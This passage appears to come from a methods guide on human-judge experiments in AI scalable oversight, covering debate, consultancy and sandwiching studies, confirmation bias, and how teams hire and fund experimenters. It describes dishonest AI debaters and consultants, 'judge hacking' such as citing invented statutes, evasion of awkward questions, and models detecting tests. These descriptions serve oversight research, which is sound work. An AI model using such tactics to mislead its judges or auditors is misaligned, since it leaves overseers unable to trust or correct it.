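The best-known case is Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model scored higher than either people alone or the model alone. Some of the multiple-choice questions were factual exam questions from MMLU, and others, from QuALITY, were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies contributed to the higher scores.

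Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversation logs and counted the messages. In 399 attempts at MMLU questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation, which wipes the model's memory and so allows cross-examination, were also less likely to be right.

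This result fits the strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspect, in which judges answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. We would not expect the result if cross-examination had produced the gain. Suppose a judge faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 40 and defers on the other 60. The model is right 70% of the time on both groups.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
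| Judge knows the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Judge doesn't know | 42 | 18 |

The judge gets all 40 of the known questions right and 42 of the other 60, for a score of 82%. The model alone would score 70%, and the judge alone would score 55%, assuming four options per question and random guesses on the 60 unknown questions. All of the pair's 12-point advantage over the model comes from questions the judge could already answer, since the judge caught none of the model's 18 errors on the deferred questions. If a later model can also answer those 40 questions correctly, it will score 82% by itself and the judge will add nothing.

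The evidence that Bowman's participants behaved this way is indirect. People probably talk longer about hard questions, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The strategy also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants could not have known the answers and the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. Recchia and colleagues therefore claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain on MMLU.

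The same doubt applies to experiments with model judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges did better in debates about TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, while the debaters' success did not depend on their capability. But the questions stayed equally hard throughout, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the result is weaker evidence that a good judge can withstand a very persuasive debater. Having each judge first answer the questions without a debate would show how much of the improvement was due to knowledge.

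### Taking away the judge's knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answers themselves. Each of the 192 participants answered one question on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers, and participants were right only 55% of the time before they got help. The assistant was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

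The instructions taught participants the techniques that Bowman's participants said had helped them, including asking for specific facts and resetting the conversation to look for contradictions. After about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. This shows that the techniques aren't enough for people who know little about the subject. It doesn't prove that they were useless in 2022, because the questions and models differed from Bowman's. The result is fairly typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

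Participants were much less accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, which the overall figure doesn't show. They were right on 72 of these 192 questions (37.5%) and, by subtraction, on about 82% of the rest.

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that even 37.5% overstates how often people caught an error. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by consulting an outside source. In the remaining 40, the participant drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. So people actually caught about 21% of the model's errors. Looking for contradictions would probably be less effective against a model that lies consistently.

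Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, and they deferred less to the model. The odds they gave to the model's answer typically rose threefold during the conversation, compared with about fivefold for participants who hadn't read the arguments.

The arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall, and these two results are consistent. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. The researchers found no loss of accuracy when the model was right, so nearly all of that four-point difference should come from the quarter of questions on which it was wrong. On those, the difference would be about 16 points. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a four-point difference overall while detecting a 16-point difference in the cases that matter most for oversight.

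Still, the split was exploratory. Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit with model judges, but their judges did worse when the overseen model was right. A new study should therefore preregister the comparison both for cases where the overseen model is right and for cases where it is wrong.

### When research strengthens a wrong belief

Participants in the first experiment had little time and no outside source to check the model against. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about twenty minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (it was right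 on 36 of the 48). Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the word it had translated as "cry".

The research questions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. By a rough calculation, the data rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point on these 48 questions, so a lack of statistical power doesn't explain the null result.

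Participants in both groups also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their written reasons suggest this happened because many took a lack of contradicting evidence as support. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe.

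Becoming more confident after a fruitless search can be rational. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 10% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 82%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 43%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 66%. With other numbers, this average would also fall or stay the same, as long as people judge the strength of their evidence correctly. In the experiment it rose, so participants must have given too much weight to what they found or to finding nothing.

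Seeing the model's answer may not have caused the problem. GPT-4 learned from much the same internet that participants searched, so the pages they found may have supported its mistakes. People who had never seen its answer might have moved toward the same mistakes. The randomised experiment can't rule this out, because everyone in it saw the answer before doing any research. A direct test would randomly assign half of the participants to do their research before seeing the answer.

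Ten people who researched the same questions without any AI answer provide some evidence that the model's answer pulled people towards its own score of 75%. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than those of the group that saw only the model's answer, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. If seeing the answer made no difference, the chance that the best two of 116 people would both come from this group of ten is under 1%. I would not rely on this pattern, though, because it was noticed afterwards and the researchers recruited the ten separately.

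The protocol, the participants or the task could have caused the null result. Two people came close to 90% with an ordinary search engine, so the task was possible. The research questions were mediocre. Experts reviewed the ones for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants' effort may also have mattered. In the first wave of 67 people, accuracy was slightly lower with the research questions (72%) than without them (74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer.

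The first wave's instructions had another flaw. They told people who finished early to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in the model's answer. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true claims, so checking them leads people to evidence that will reassure them. The second wave dropped this instruction and confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the instruction can't be the whole cause. A better version might ask people to spend half their time building the strongest case for the other answer.

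### What the New York judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues tagged the failed human sessions, and the tags suggest what went wrong. The table lists the main causes, the share of those sessions with each cause, and a change that might address it. A session can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest expert didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% | Train the experts or use stronger ones |
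| The judge overlooked a clear argument | 38% | 20% | Train judges, or list the disputed claims for them |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | Require a second round |
| An expert didn't answer the other's points | 21% | 0% | Require a reply to each disputed claim |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% | Check the judge's understanding first |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% | Require another round after a change |
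| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | none | 52% | Add an opponent |

The last cause is the strongest argument for debate. It accounts for about 13 of the 96 consultancies, or 14%, which is more than debate's ten-point lead in accuracy. Judges sometimes got the evidence out of the consultant by careful questioning, but they had to guess what was missing. Better training for judges would therefore only partly solve the problem, and a more skilled consultant would make it worse.

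Failures are more hopeful when they happen because debaters missed evidence, since stronger debaters should miss less. But stronger debaters could also lie better, which might cancel the benefit, so this needs an experiment. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about a long text and found that model judges became more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. Together with Khan and colleagues' similar results with more persuasive debaters, this gives reasonable support to the idea that missed evidence becomes less of a problem as debaters improve.

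Stopping too early looks like the easiest problem to fix, but the table can't show that it caused any mistakes. Six of the 24 failed debates ended after one round. If 39 of all 154 debates ended that early, we would expect about six of them to fail even if stopping early were harmless. If only 15 did, judges who stopped early were wrong 40% of the time. A team should code a sample of successful sessions as well as the failures. It could also require a second round in a random half of the debates and see whether accuracy improves.

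Michael and colleagues acknowledge that reading failed sessions is also limited because it shows what the honest debater could have done better but not what a cleverer liar would have tried. Some of the 84% of debates that ended well may have done so only because the dishonest debater missed a winning argument.

### Protocol, participants or task

In the same study, AI debates did no better than AI consultancies, and records of the debaters' behaviour can help explain why. GPT-4 supplied little evidence, with the two debaters together providing 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in human debates. Of what they quoted, 35% repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. On a five-point scale, judges rated how well the debaters engaged with each other's arguments at 1.6 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for people. The rules and the stories were the same in both cases,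 so the debaters are the most likely cause of the null result, and we can infer little from it about how debate would work with better ones.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues' null results from 2022 are harder to diagnose. The cause could be the short debates, a weakness of the protocol, or the 90 seconds that judges had to skim the story, a weakness of the task. Later evidence counts somewhat against blaming the protocol. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of rounds made little difference to model judges, and Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals without measurable loss. If human judges are similar, the 90 seconds may have mattered more, perhaps because judges trusted their own impression of the story over the debaters' quotations. Nobody could tell which cause was responsible from the original accuracy figures. An experiment that varied the number of turns and access to the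 story separately would settle the question.

Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple protocols they tried, which did not include a debate with several turns. Recchia also co-wrote a study of debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). Any limit found in free-form debate may come from the free-form format rather than from debate in general. In the OpenAI trials, for instance, dishonest debaters could ignore awkward questions until the team introduced structured rounds. A team that finds no benefit from free-form debate should check its transcripts for such evasion before giving up on debate.

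### Measures to plan in advance

The most informative addition to an overall accuracy figure is separate accuracy for cases where the expert was right and cases where the expert was wrong. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had similar accuracy with human and AI consultants. But with human consultants, most mistakes came from believing a liar, while with GPT-4, judges were more often wrong when it was telling the truth. Judges therefore needed to be more suspicious of the human consultants and less suspicious of GPT-4.

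If the team also records an answer before the session, it can divide the results into four groups. Here are two invented protocols. In each, the expert is right in 75 of 100 sessions about lease disputes.

| Judge's first answer | Expert's answer | Sessions | Finally right, protocol A | Finally right, protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 42 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 30 | 19 |
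| Right | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| All | | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Both protocols have an accuracy of 75%. Under A, judges always accept the expert's answer. Under B, they reject 14 of the 25 wrong answers, but also 14 of the 75 right ones. If the expert became less honest and was right only half the time, and judges kept behaving as before, accuracy would fall to 50% under A and 69% under B.

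The middle two rows give the deferral rate, which is how often judges who initially disagree with the expert end up agreeing. Under A it is 100%. Under B it is 63% when the expert is right and 33% when the expert is wrong, and this gap shows that judges can tell good advice from bad. Reversals (changes from the first answer in either direction) also matter because good and bad changes can cancel out, as they nearly did in Carro and colleagues' consultancies. A debate has no single expert to defer to, but researchers can ask the model directly which answer it prefers and split the results by whether that answer is right.

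The team should decide before the study which transcripts it will read and how it will code them. It should read successes as well as failures, since only 40 of the 72 apparent catches in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment were real. If participants do research, the team can use logs or screen recordings to see whether they looked for evidence against the expert's answer or only checked the claims in its favour.

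Judges' stated reasons can suggest causes but are weak evidence of them. Bowman's participants credited their questioning, which may have contributed less than they thought. Comparing the reasons with the logs will expose some errors, such as when a judge claims to have checked a clause but never opened the lease. The team can test a suspected cause on new judges. If it suspects that debates failed because the honest debater overlooked a key quotation, it could randomly assign new judges to read those debates either unchanged or with the quotation added.

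## How research teams acquire these skills

Few people have all the skills that a human-judge study needs. A machine-learning researcher can usually build the debaters but may never have applied for ethics approval, and a psychologist who has run dozens of experiments may never have come across a debate protocol. Teams have hired experimenters, worked with university partners, funded outsiders, learned as they went, and paid companies to supply participants. Nobody has compared these routes directly, so a team has to reason from a few cases.

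### OpenAI's 2019 call and what followed

Askell made the case for social scientists in a 2018 talk in London. OpenAI acted on it the following February, when it published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and announced that it was hiring social scientists to work full time on experiments with people. Applicants needed to understand human cognition, behaviour and ethics and to know how to design a rigorous experiment, but the work did not require a background in machine learning. OpenAI considered many fields suitable, including experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law.

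OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and continued to meet regularly with people there. Through these contacts they could get advice from several disciplines, but they still needed someone to run the experiments.

Human-subjects work in scalable oversight mainly suits people who have run many experiments on human participants, can program, and are comfortable working with machine-learning researchers every day. Most of them have a doctorate in computational cognitive science or quantitative psychology. "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" led many readers to think the field had jobs for social scientists of every kind, but an economist with a master's degree who had never written code would have struggled to get one. The whole field had perhaps two such openings a year at most in the early 2020s.

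OpenAI does not seem to have announced who, if anyone, filled the posts in its 2019 call. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran the experiments later that year and found in the process that online workers hurried through debates. An experienced experimenter might have warned them, but we can't tell whether they had one. The call is therefore good evidence that OpenAI saw a gap, but it hardly helps us judge whether hiring filled it.

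### Hiring at DeepMind and the AI Security Institute

The idea spread partly because Irving moved to DeepMind and later became Chief Scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both organisations have sought cognitive scientists for alignment work.

Shah (2022) advertised jobs on DeepMind's alignment teams for people with backgrounds in machine learning or cognitive science. The cognitive scientists needed a research record in their own field but, as in OpenAI's call, no experience with machine learning. They would design and lead experiments with people alone or with people and models together. However, at least one applicant for a role of this kind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people. A company that selects this way may reject the best experimenters before asking them about experiments.

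DeepMind's later work on amplified oversight had authors with different training. Sophie Bridgers has a doctorate in psychology. Her co-author Rishub Jain explains in *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm* that he had worked at the company for about seven years, two of them on scalable oversight and the rest on projects such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. This mix suits experiments in which people and models work together, since either author alone would have had a lot to learn.

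Voudouris is "the cognitive scientist" on the AI Security Institute's Alignment Team and completed a doctorate in psychology at Cambridge in 2024. Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors, is also a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, though his responsibility at the institute is the societal impact of AI. The proposal for debate by jury shows what a hire like Voudouris can add. Psychologists' knowledge that people often share biases led to a new question about the protocol and a possible improvement to it. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

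If a team has only one experimenter, a design mistake can survive because no colleague knows enough to notice it. It also takes at least two people to code transcripts reliably. A lone specialist would benefit from outside collaborators, such as those Voudouris has at Harvard, Edinburgh and New York University.

Companies also want these skills for other purposes. OpenAI has advertised for a *People Research Scientist* with experience in "AI-assisted workflows, algorithmic systems, and human-AI decision processes". The preferred degrees include quantitative psychology, industrial-organisational psychology and behavioural economics. Someone with this background could do much of the work described in earlier sections, but the job involves sensitive employee data and is unrelated to oversight protocols. Oversight teams may therefore have to compete with other departments of the same company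 for experimenters.

### Working with a university

Two established researchers can form a partnership without either changing jobs. UC Irvine's *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025) announces a $900,000 National Science Foundation grant to Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist, and Mark Steyvers, who chairs the university's department of cognitive sciences. They will spend four years studying how people and AI systems can make better decisions together.

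The grant of $225,000 a year has to support work in both fields. University partners often bring an ethics committee and students who want to learn the methods, but they also have teaching duties and need publishable results, which may not be the results an AI developer needs most. Before starting, the partners should agree who chooses the main comparison, who may publish an unwelcome result, and what happens if a better model appears halfway through the study.

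Researchers who don't yet have a partner can look for one at a workshop. Voudouris and colleagues proposed a four-hour workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, with six talks, a panel and half an hour for small groups to discuss which experiments would help most. One of its four organising questions is how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, and three of the six talks are relevant to it. Marcel Binz's planned talk, "Post-training makes language models less human-like", also matters for oversight experiments, because a less human-like model is probably a worse substitute for a human judge. The organisers planned to end by explaining how to get funding from the AI Security Institute or collaborate with it. Researchers could meet a collaborator at a workshop this short, but they would need to learn how to run a debate study elsewhere.

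### Funding outside researchers

Funders can also pay experienced people to work at other organisations. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $408,255 over two years for Modulo Research, where Gabriel Recchia, a cognitive scientist by training, led work on sandwiching experiments. Through a separate programme, Open Philanthropy divided $15.7 million among many researchers, including Samuel Bowman of New York University, who received support for work on human feedback.

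The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, is much larger. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and 60 received grants. That is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of those shortlisted. The UK government announced in February 2026 that the winners came from eight countries. The programme's £27 million would average £450,000 per project, but actual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

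AISI asks for the kind of study this reference describes in the programme's cognitive science agenda. Besides the questions about confidence, discussion and juries covered earlier, AISI notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone or crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. It also asks which questions help a person work out whether a stronger model is right. Psychologists could start on this with their existing methods for measuring how much information a question can be expected to yield.

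It is less clear how much of the money went to experiments with human judges. The institute chose three grants to illustrate the range: one for a safer AI design, one for applying economic theory to AI control, and one for making training more predictable. Another grant went to economists who study trust and misalignment between people and AI (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026), and another to a team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) that studies whether models can detect when they are being tested. None of these five descriptions mentions human judges. Cognitive science is among the fields that received grants, so some of the other 55 projects may well use human judges, but the published agenda doesn't guarantee that any will.

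Irving advises attracting outsiders by writing problems down concretely and in the language of their discipline. Edmund Lau summarises this advice in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of a talk Irving gave in October 2025. For example, a psychologist could begin planning an experiment the same day if asked "Does a judge who has asked one question of each expert reject more false claims than a judge who has asked none?", but can do little with "make debate robust".

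Teams can't rely on the programme to fund their next study. In February 2026 the institute expected to open another round that summer, but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. AI companies also fund outside work, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* describes its $7.5 million contribution to the project. An outside team that takes a developer's money should preregister its main comparison, because readers may otherwise suspect that the funder influenced which results the team reported.

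### Learning on the job and buying participants

The New York University group did not need a grant programme in cognitive science to acquire these skills. Julian Michael trained as a computer scientist and Bowman as a linguist, and the group learned much of what it needed by running pilot debates among its own members. Its experimental design shows how much a team can learn this way, but the consultancy comparison came late, and an experienced experimenter might have added it sooner.

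Carro and colleagues modelled their group discussions on an experiment by Navajas and colleagues. A published design spares a team many small decisions, such as how long groups should talk. The team still needs to check that the design's original purpose matches its own.

Newcomers can learn from an experienced mentor. SPAR, a programme that matches aspiring researchers with mentors, lists Jain's scalable oversight project on helping people and AI identify harmful conversations together. The team has 25 advisors and mentees. The project's first phase cost $18,000, 90% of which went on human experiments through Prolific. Jain then planned to spend another $30,000, half on human experiments and the rest on running and fine-tuning models and on subscriptions for the mentees.

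The first phase's $16,200 would buy nearly 1,700 usable verdicts at $9.60 each, the rate for the one-off panel in the earlier budget. That is more than three times the 514 independent verdicts needed to detect a ten-point lead at 80% power, so a small team can recruit enough participants quite cheaply. A recruitment company finds them, handles payments and removes some of the bad accounts, but it won't notice if every hard question ends up in the same condition.

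For a single study, I would start with an outside experimenter who reviews the plan before recruitment and the analysis before publication. Twenty hours at $150 an hour is $3,000, less than the participants would cost. A team that expects to run studies for years should hire an experimenter, because much of the useful knowledge (which questions give away the answer, which instructions people misread) builds up from one study to the next. Partnerships and grants make more sense when the question interests the outside researcher as much as it interests the team.

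### Which fields teach which skills

"Psychologist" is too broad a job description. A clinical psychologist and a psychologist who studies vision may have little training in common, and some of the best preparation for an oversight study comes from outside psychology.

| Skill | Fields that teach it | What people from those fields may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Designing conditions and controls | Experimental psychology, behavioural economics | Practice with experts who respond to each other |
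| Writing questions that measure what they should | Psychometrics, survey research | Experience with long arguments |
| Recruiting and screening online | Survey research, online experiments | Ways to detect the latest AI agents |
| Eliciting honest probabilities | Experimental economics, forecasting research | Simple explanations for novices |
| Labelling transcripts reliably | Computational linguistics, communication research | Knowledge of how debaters cheat |
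| Analysing judges and questions together | Psycholinguistics, education research, biostatistics | Familiarity with model-generated material |
| Studying juries and discussion | Social psychology, political science, law | Experience with debaters trained to win |
| Keeping people alert to rare failures | Human factors, applied cognitive psychology | Knowledge of software and AI agents |
| Protecting participants | Any field with human participants, especially medicine | Experience of review outside a university |

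Psycholinguists are particularly well suited to the analysis. They routinely show the same set of sentences to many people, and they learn early that the sentences are a sample too, because a result that holds for thirty sentences may not hold for the next thirty. An experiment in which judges assess lease disputes has the same structure. Researchers used to giving each participant a questionnaire may never have needed a model with random variation across both participants and items.

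Experimental economists are good at designing incentives but have a strong rule against deceiving participants, and some of their journals reject studies that use deception. Psychologists more often allow it if researchers explain it to participants afterwards. An economist might therefore object to a consultant who lies to judges. Telling judges in advance that the consultant may be defending a false answer should satisfy both groups, but a mixed team needs to agree on this before applying for ethics approval.

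Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is easy to overlook. AISI also wants experiments on people who audit AI systems that might be trying to cause harm. Nearly everything these auditors see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and an auditor catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The auditor raises 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. An auditor who learns this from experience may well stop raising alarms. Airport security faces a similar problem, and one remedy is to insert images of fake weapons into the scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An oversight team could likewise insert known failures into the auditor's work.

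### What a psychologist must learn about oversight

A psychologist who already knows how to run experiments still has to learn what oversight experiments are for. A bias that appears in 2% of judgements is a minor finding in most psychology, but it can become a major one in oversight because of judge hacking, in which a debater learns to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose judges of lease disputes are wrong 20% of the time, but 60% of the time when an expert cites an invented statute. If experts do this in only 2% of disputes, the overall error rate is 20.8% and few researchers would investigate. A debater trained on these verdicts could learn to cite an invented statute every time, which would raise the error rate to 60%. The psychologist therefore has to look for the worst case a debater could find, as well as measuring the average.

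The psychologist also needs to understand why a protocol has its rules. For debate, that means knowing how it is supposed to reward honesty, why obfuscated arguments threaten that, and which comparison would show that the rebuttals matter. Reading the theory helps, but playing the liar in a few debates is probably the quickest way to learn. Someone who tries to win the lease case for the wrong side will soon notice that they can ignore a question without hurting their chances, unless the rules make them reply.

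Some theoretical requirements don't look like ordinary psychological hypotheses. For example, AISI notes that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the input should not greatly change the output. A few reversed verdicts may therefore be the main result, though a psychologist might average them away as noise. A team could run a simple test of stability by rewording one unimportant sentence in a debate, showing the two versions to different groups, and comparing their verdicts. This may require larger groups than comparing two protocols does, because the team wants to find the particular debates that are unstable.

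Language models are also unusual experimental material because a company may change or withdraw a model during the study, and the same prompt can produce a different speech each time. The experimenter should record the exact model version and settings and save every transcript. If the judges don't need to ask questions, the experimenter should also generate all the debates before recruitment. The machine-learning researchers can do this technical work, but the experimenter has to know to ask for it.

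### Objections to hiring from psychology

A team that hires a psychologist for their knowledge of biases may build a protocol around effects that don't exist, because many published psychology findings have failed to replicate. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. About half of the results from cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology.

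Psychology's replication failures are a good reason to distrust findings that nobody has replicated, but a weaker reason to distrust the field's methods. Many psychologists responded by preregistering their studies, using larger samples and publishing their data, and a small oversight study needs the same practices. A team without an experimenter would still face the temptations that lead to unreliable findings, and might not recognise them. The team should look for candidates who have preregistered work or tried to replicate their own results, and should test any remedy for bias it borrows from psychology before relying on it.

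The second objection is that these studies are slow, but results about people can last longer than results about models. The New York study took almost a year from the first pilots to the final results, and the Irvine grant will last until about 2029, when few will care how well people work with today's models. Yet Recchia and colleagues learned something useful in 2025 from conversations recorded for a 2022 study, although the model involved was outdated. People change too, and someone who has used chatbots for years may trust them differently from a newcomer.

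A team can also reuse its preparation from one model to the next, which makes slow preparation easier to justify. If the questions, ethics approval, analysis code and trained judges are already in place, testing a new debater mostly requires new transcripts and verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected the verdicts for their final test in four weeks. The ethics application should describe the kinds of model and argument the team expects to use, so that the team doesn't need a new review for every release.

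These skills may still be needed even if models soon replace human raters. Lau and Irving accept that developers are trying hard to automate human feedback, but point out that researchers still check samples of the data and outputs themselves. Those checks may affect more training than the old ratings did, because each one can lead to a change in an automated system. Finding out whether people do them well requires experiments.

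Nobody has shown that hiring experimenters improves oversight research, and I find this the hardest objection to answer. Recchia's training may explain why his team asked whether people had really caught the model's errors, or he may be a careful researcher who would have asked anyway. The New York group produced a strong study under people trained in computing and linguistics. Comparing the teams' results can't settle whether hiring experimenters helps, because there are so few teams and they differ in so many other ways.

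A funder could test whether brief help from an experienced experimenter, which costs less than a hire, improves study plans. It could offer twenty hours of help to a randomly chosen half of its projects, then ask reviewers who don't know which projects received it to score the final plans. With 30 projects in each group, the test would have about an 86% chance of detecting a large improvement of 0.8 standard deviations, but just under an even chance of detecting a moderate one of 0.5. That would take 60 projects that study people, probably more than any one funder has now. Until someone runs such a test, the case for hiring rests on mistakes in earlier studies that a trained person could plausibly have prevented. I think those mistakes justify paying for advice on every study. The case for a permanent post is weaker unless the team has several studies to run.

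### A work sample

Because a degree is an uncertain guide, a team should give candidates a piece of the actual work. The following exercise takes about three hours, and the team should pay candidates for it. It begins with an invented study.

> A team compares debate with consultancy on 40 lease disputes. Ten judges each decide 20 after a debate in March. Ten other judges each decide the remaining 20 after a consultancy in June. The instructions warn everyone that some arguments will be false. After the verdicts, the team drops judges who fail an attention check and replaces them. Judges are right in 168 of 200 debates (84%) and 148 of 200 consultancies (74%). The team reports p = 0.014 and concludes that debaters expose each other's lies.

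The candidate first lists the faults in order of importance and says which ones the team can still repair. The two protocols used different disputes, different judges and different months, so any of these could explain the lead. Replacing judges after they had seen a protocol could favour whichever protocol drove away more careless judges. The conclusion about lies goes beyond the data, because the study had no condition in which judges read both sides without rebuttals. The warning about false arguments is good practice, included as a decoy. A candidate who calls it a serious flaw may be reciting a checklist.

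The candidate then reanalyses the result. The reported p-value was calculated as if all 400 verdicts were independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same judge, the design effect is 1.95 and p rises to about 0.08. If the disputes also vary in difficulty by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, p is about 0.17. The candidate should see that the analysis must account for variation among both judges and disputes, and that no analysis can separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the month. They don't need to reach the exact figures above.

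In the final hour, the candidate redesigns the study without changing the number of verdicts and writes the best dishonest argument they can for one dispute. The team then asks how a debater trained on the verdicts might exploit the new design. The scoring guide below gives the most weight to judgement about the design.

| Part | Points | A strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 30 | Puts the confounded comparison first and leaves the decoy alone |
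| Analysis | 20 | Accounts for judges and disputes, and gives an interval |
| New design | 30 | Runs both protocols at once on the same disputes, without showing any judge the same dispute twice |
| Dishonest argument | 10 | Would fool a careful person who can't read the lease |
| Exploitation | 10 | Names a specific tactic and a way to test for it |

Psychologists will probably lose points on the last two parts and machine-learning researchers on the first three. Candidates can learn the oversight material after joining, so a weak score on it matters less than failing to notice that the protocols used different disputes. An existing team can do the exercise together and pay for advice on the kinds of faults that nobody finds.

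Two people should mark the answers with the names removed and compare their scores before discussing them. The team should also try the exercise on a few experimenters whose work it trusts and a few colleagues who have never run a human study. If both groups score the same, the exercise doesn't measure experience.

A current language model could probably find many of the written faults, so the team should run the exercise on one first and use its score as the baseline. Candidates may also use a model if they then defend their answer in a half-hour conversation in which the interviewer changes one fact. The new fact might be that only eight judges are available, or that half of them have already read the leases. Candidates who copied the design without understanding it will usually find it difficult to work out what has to change.
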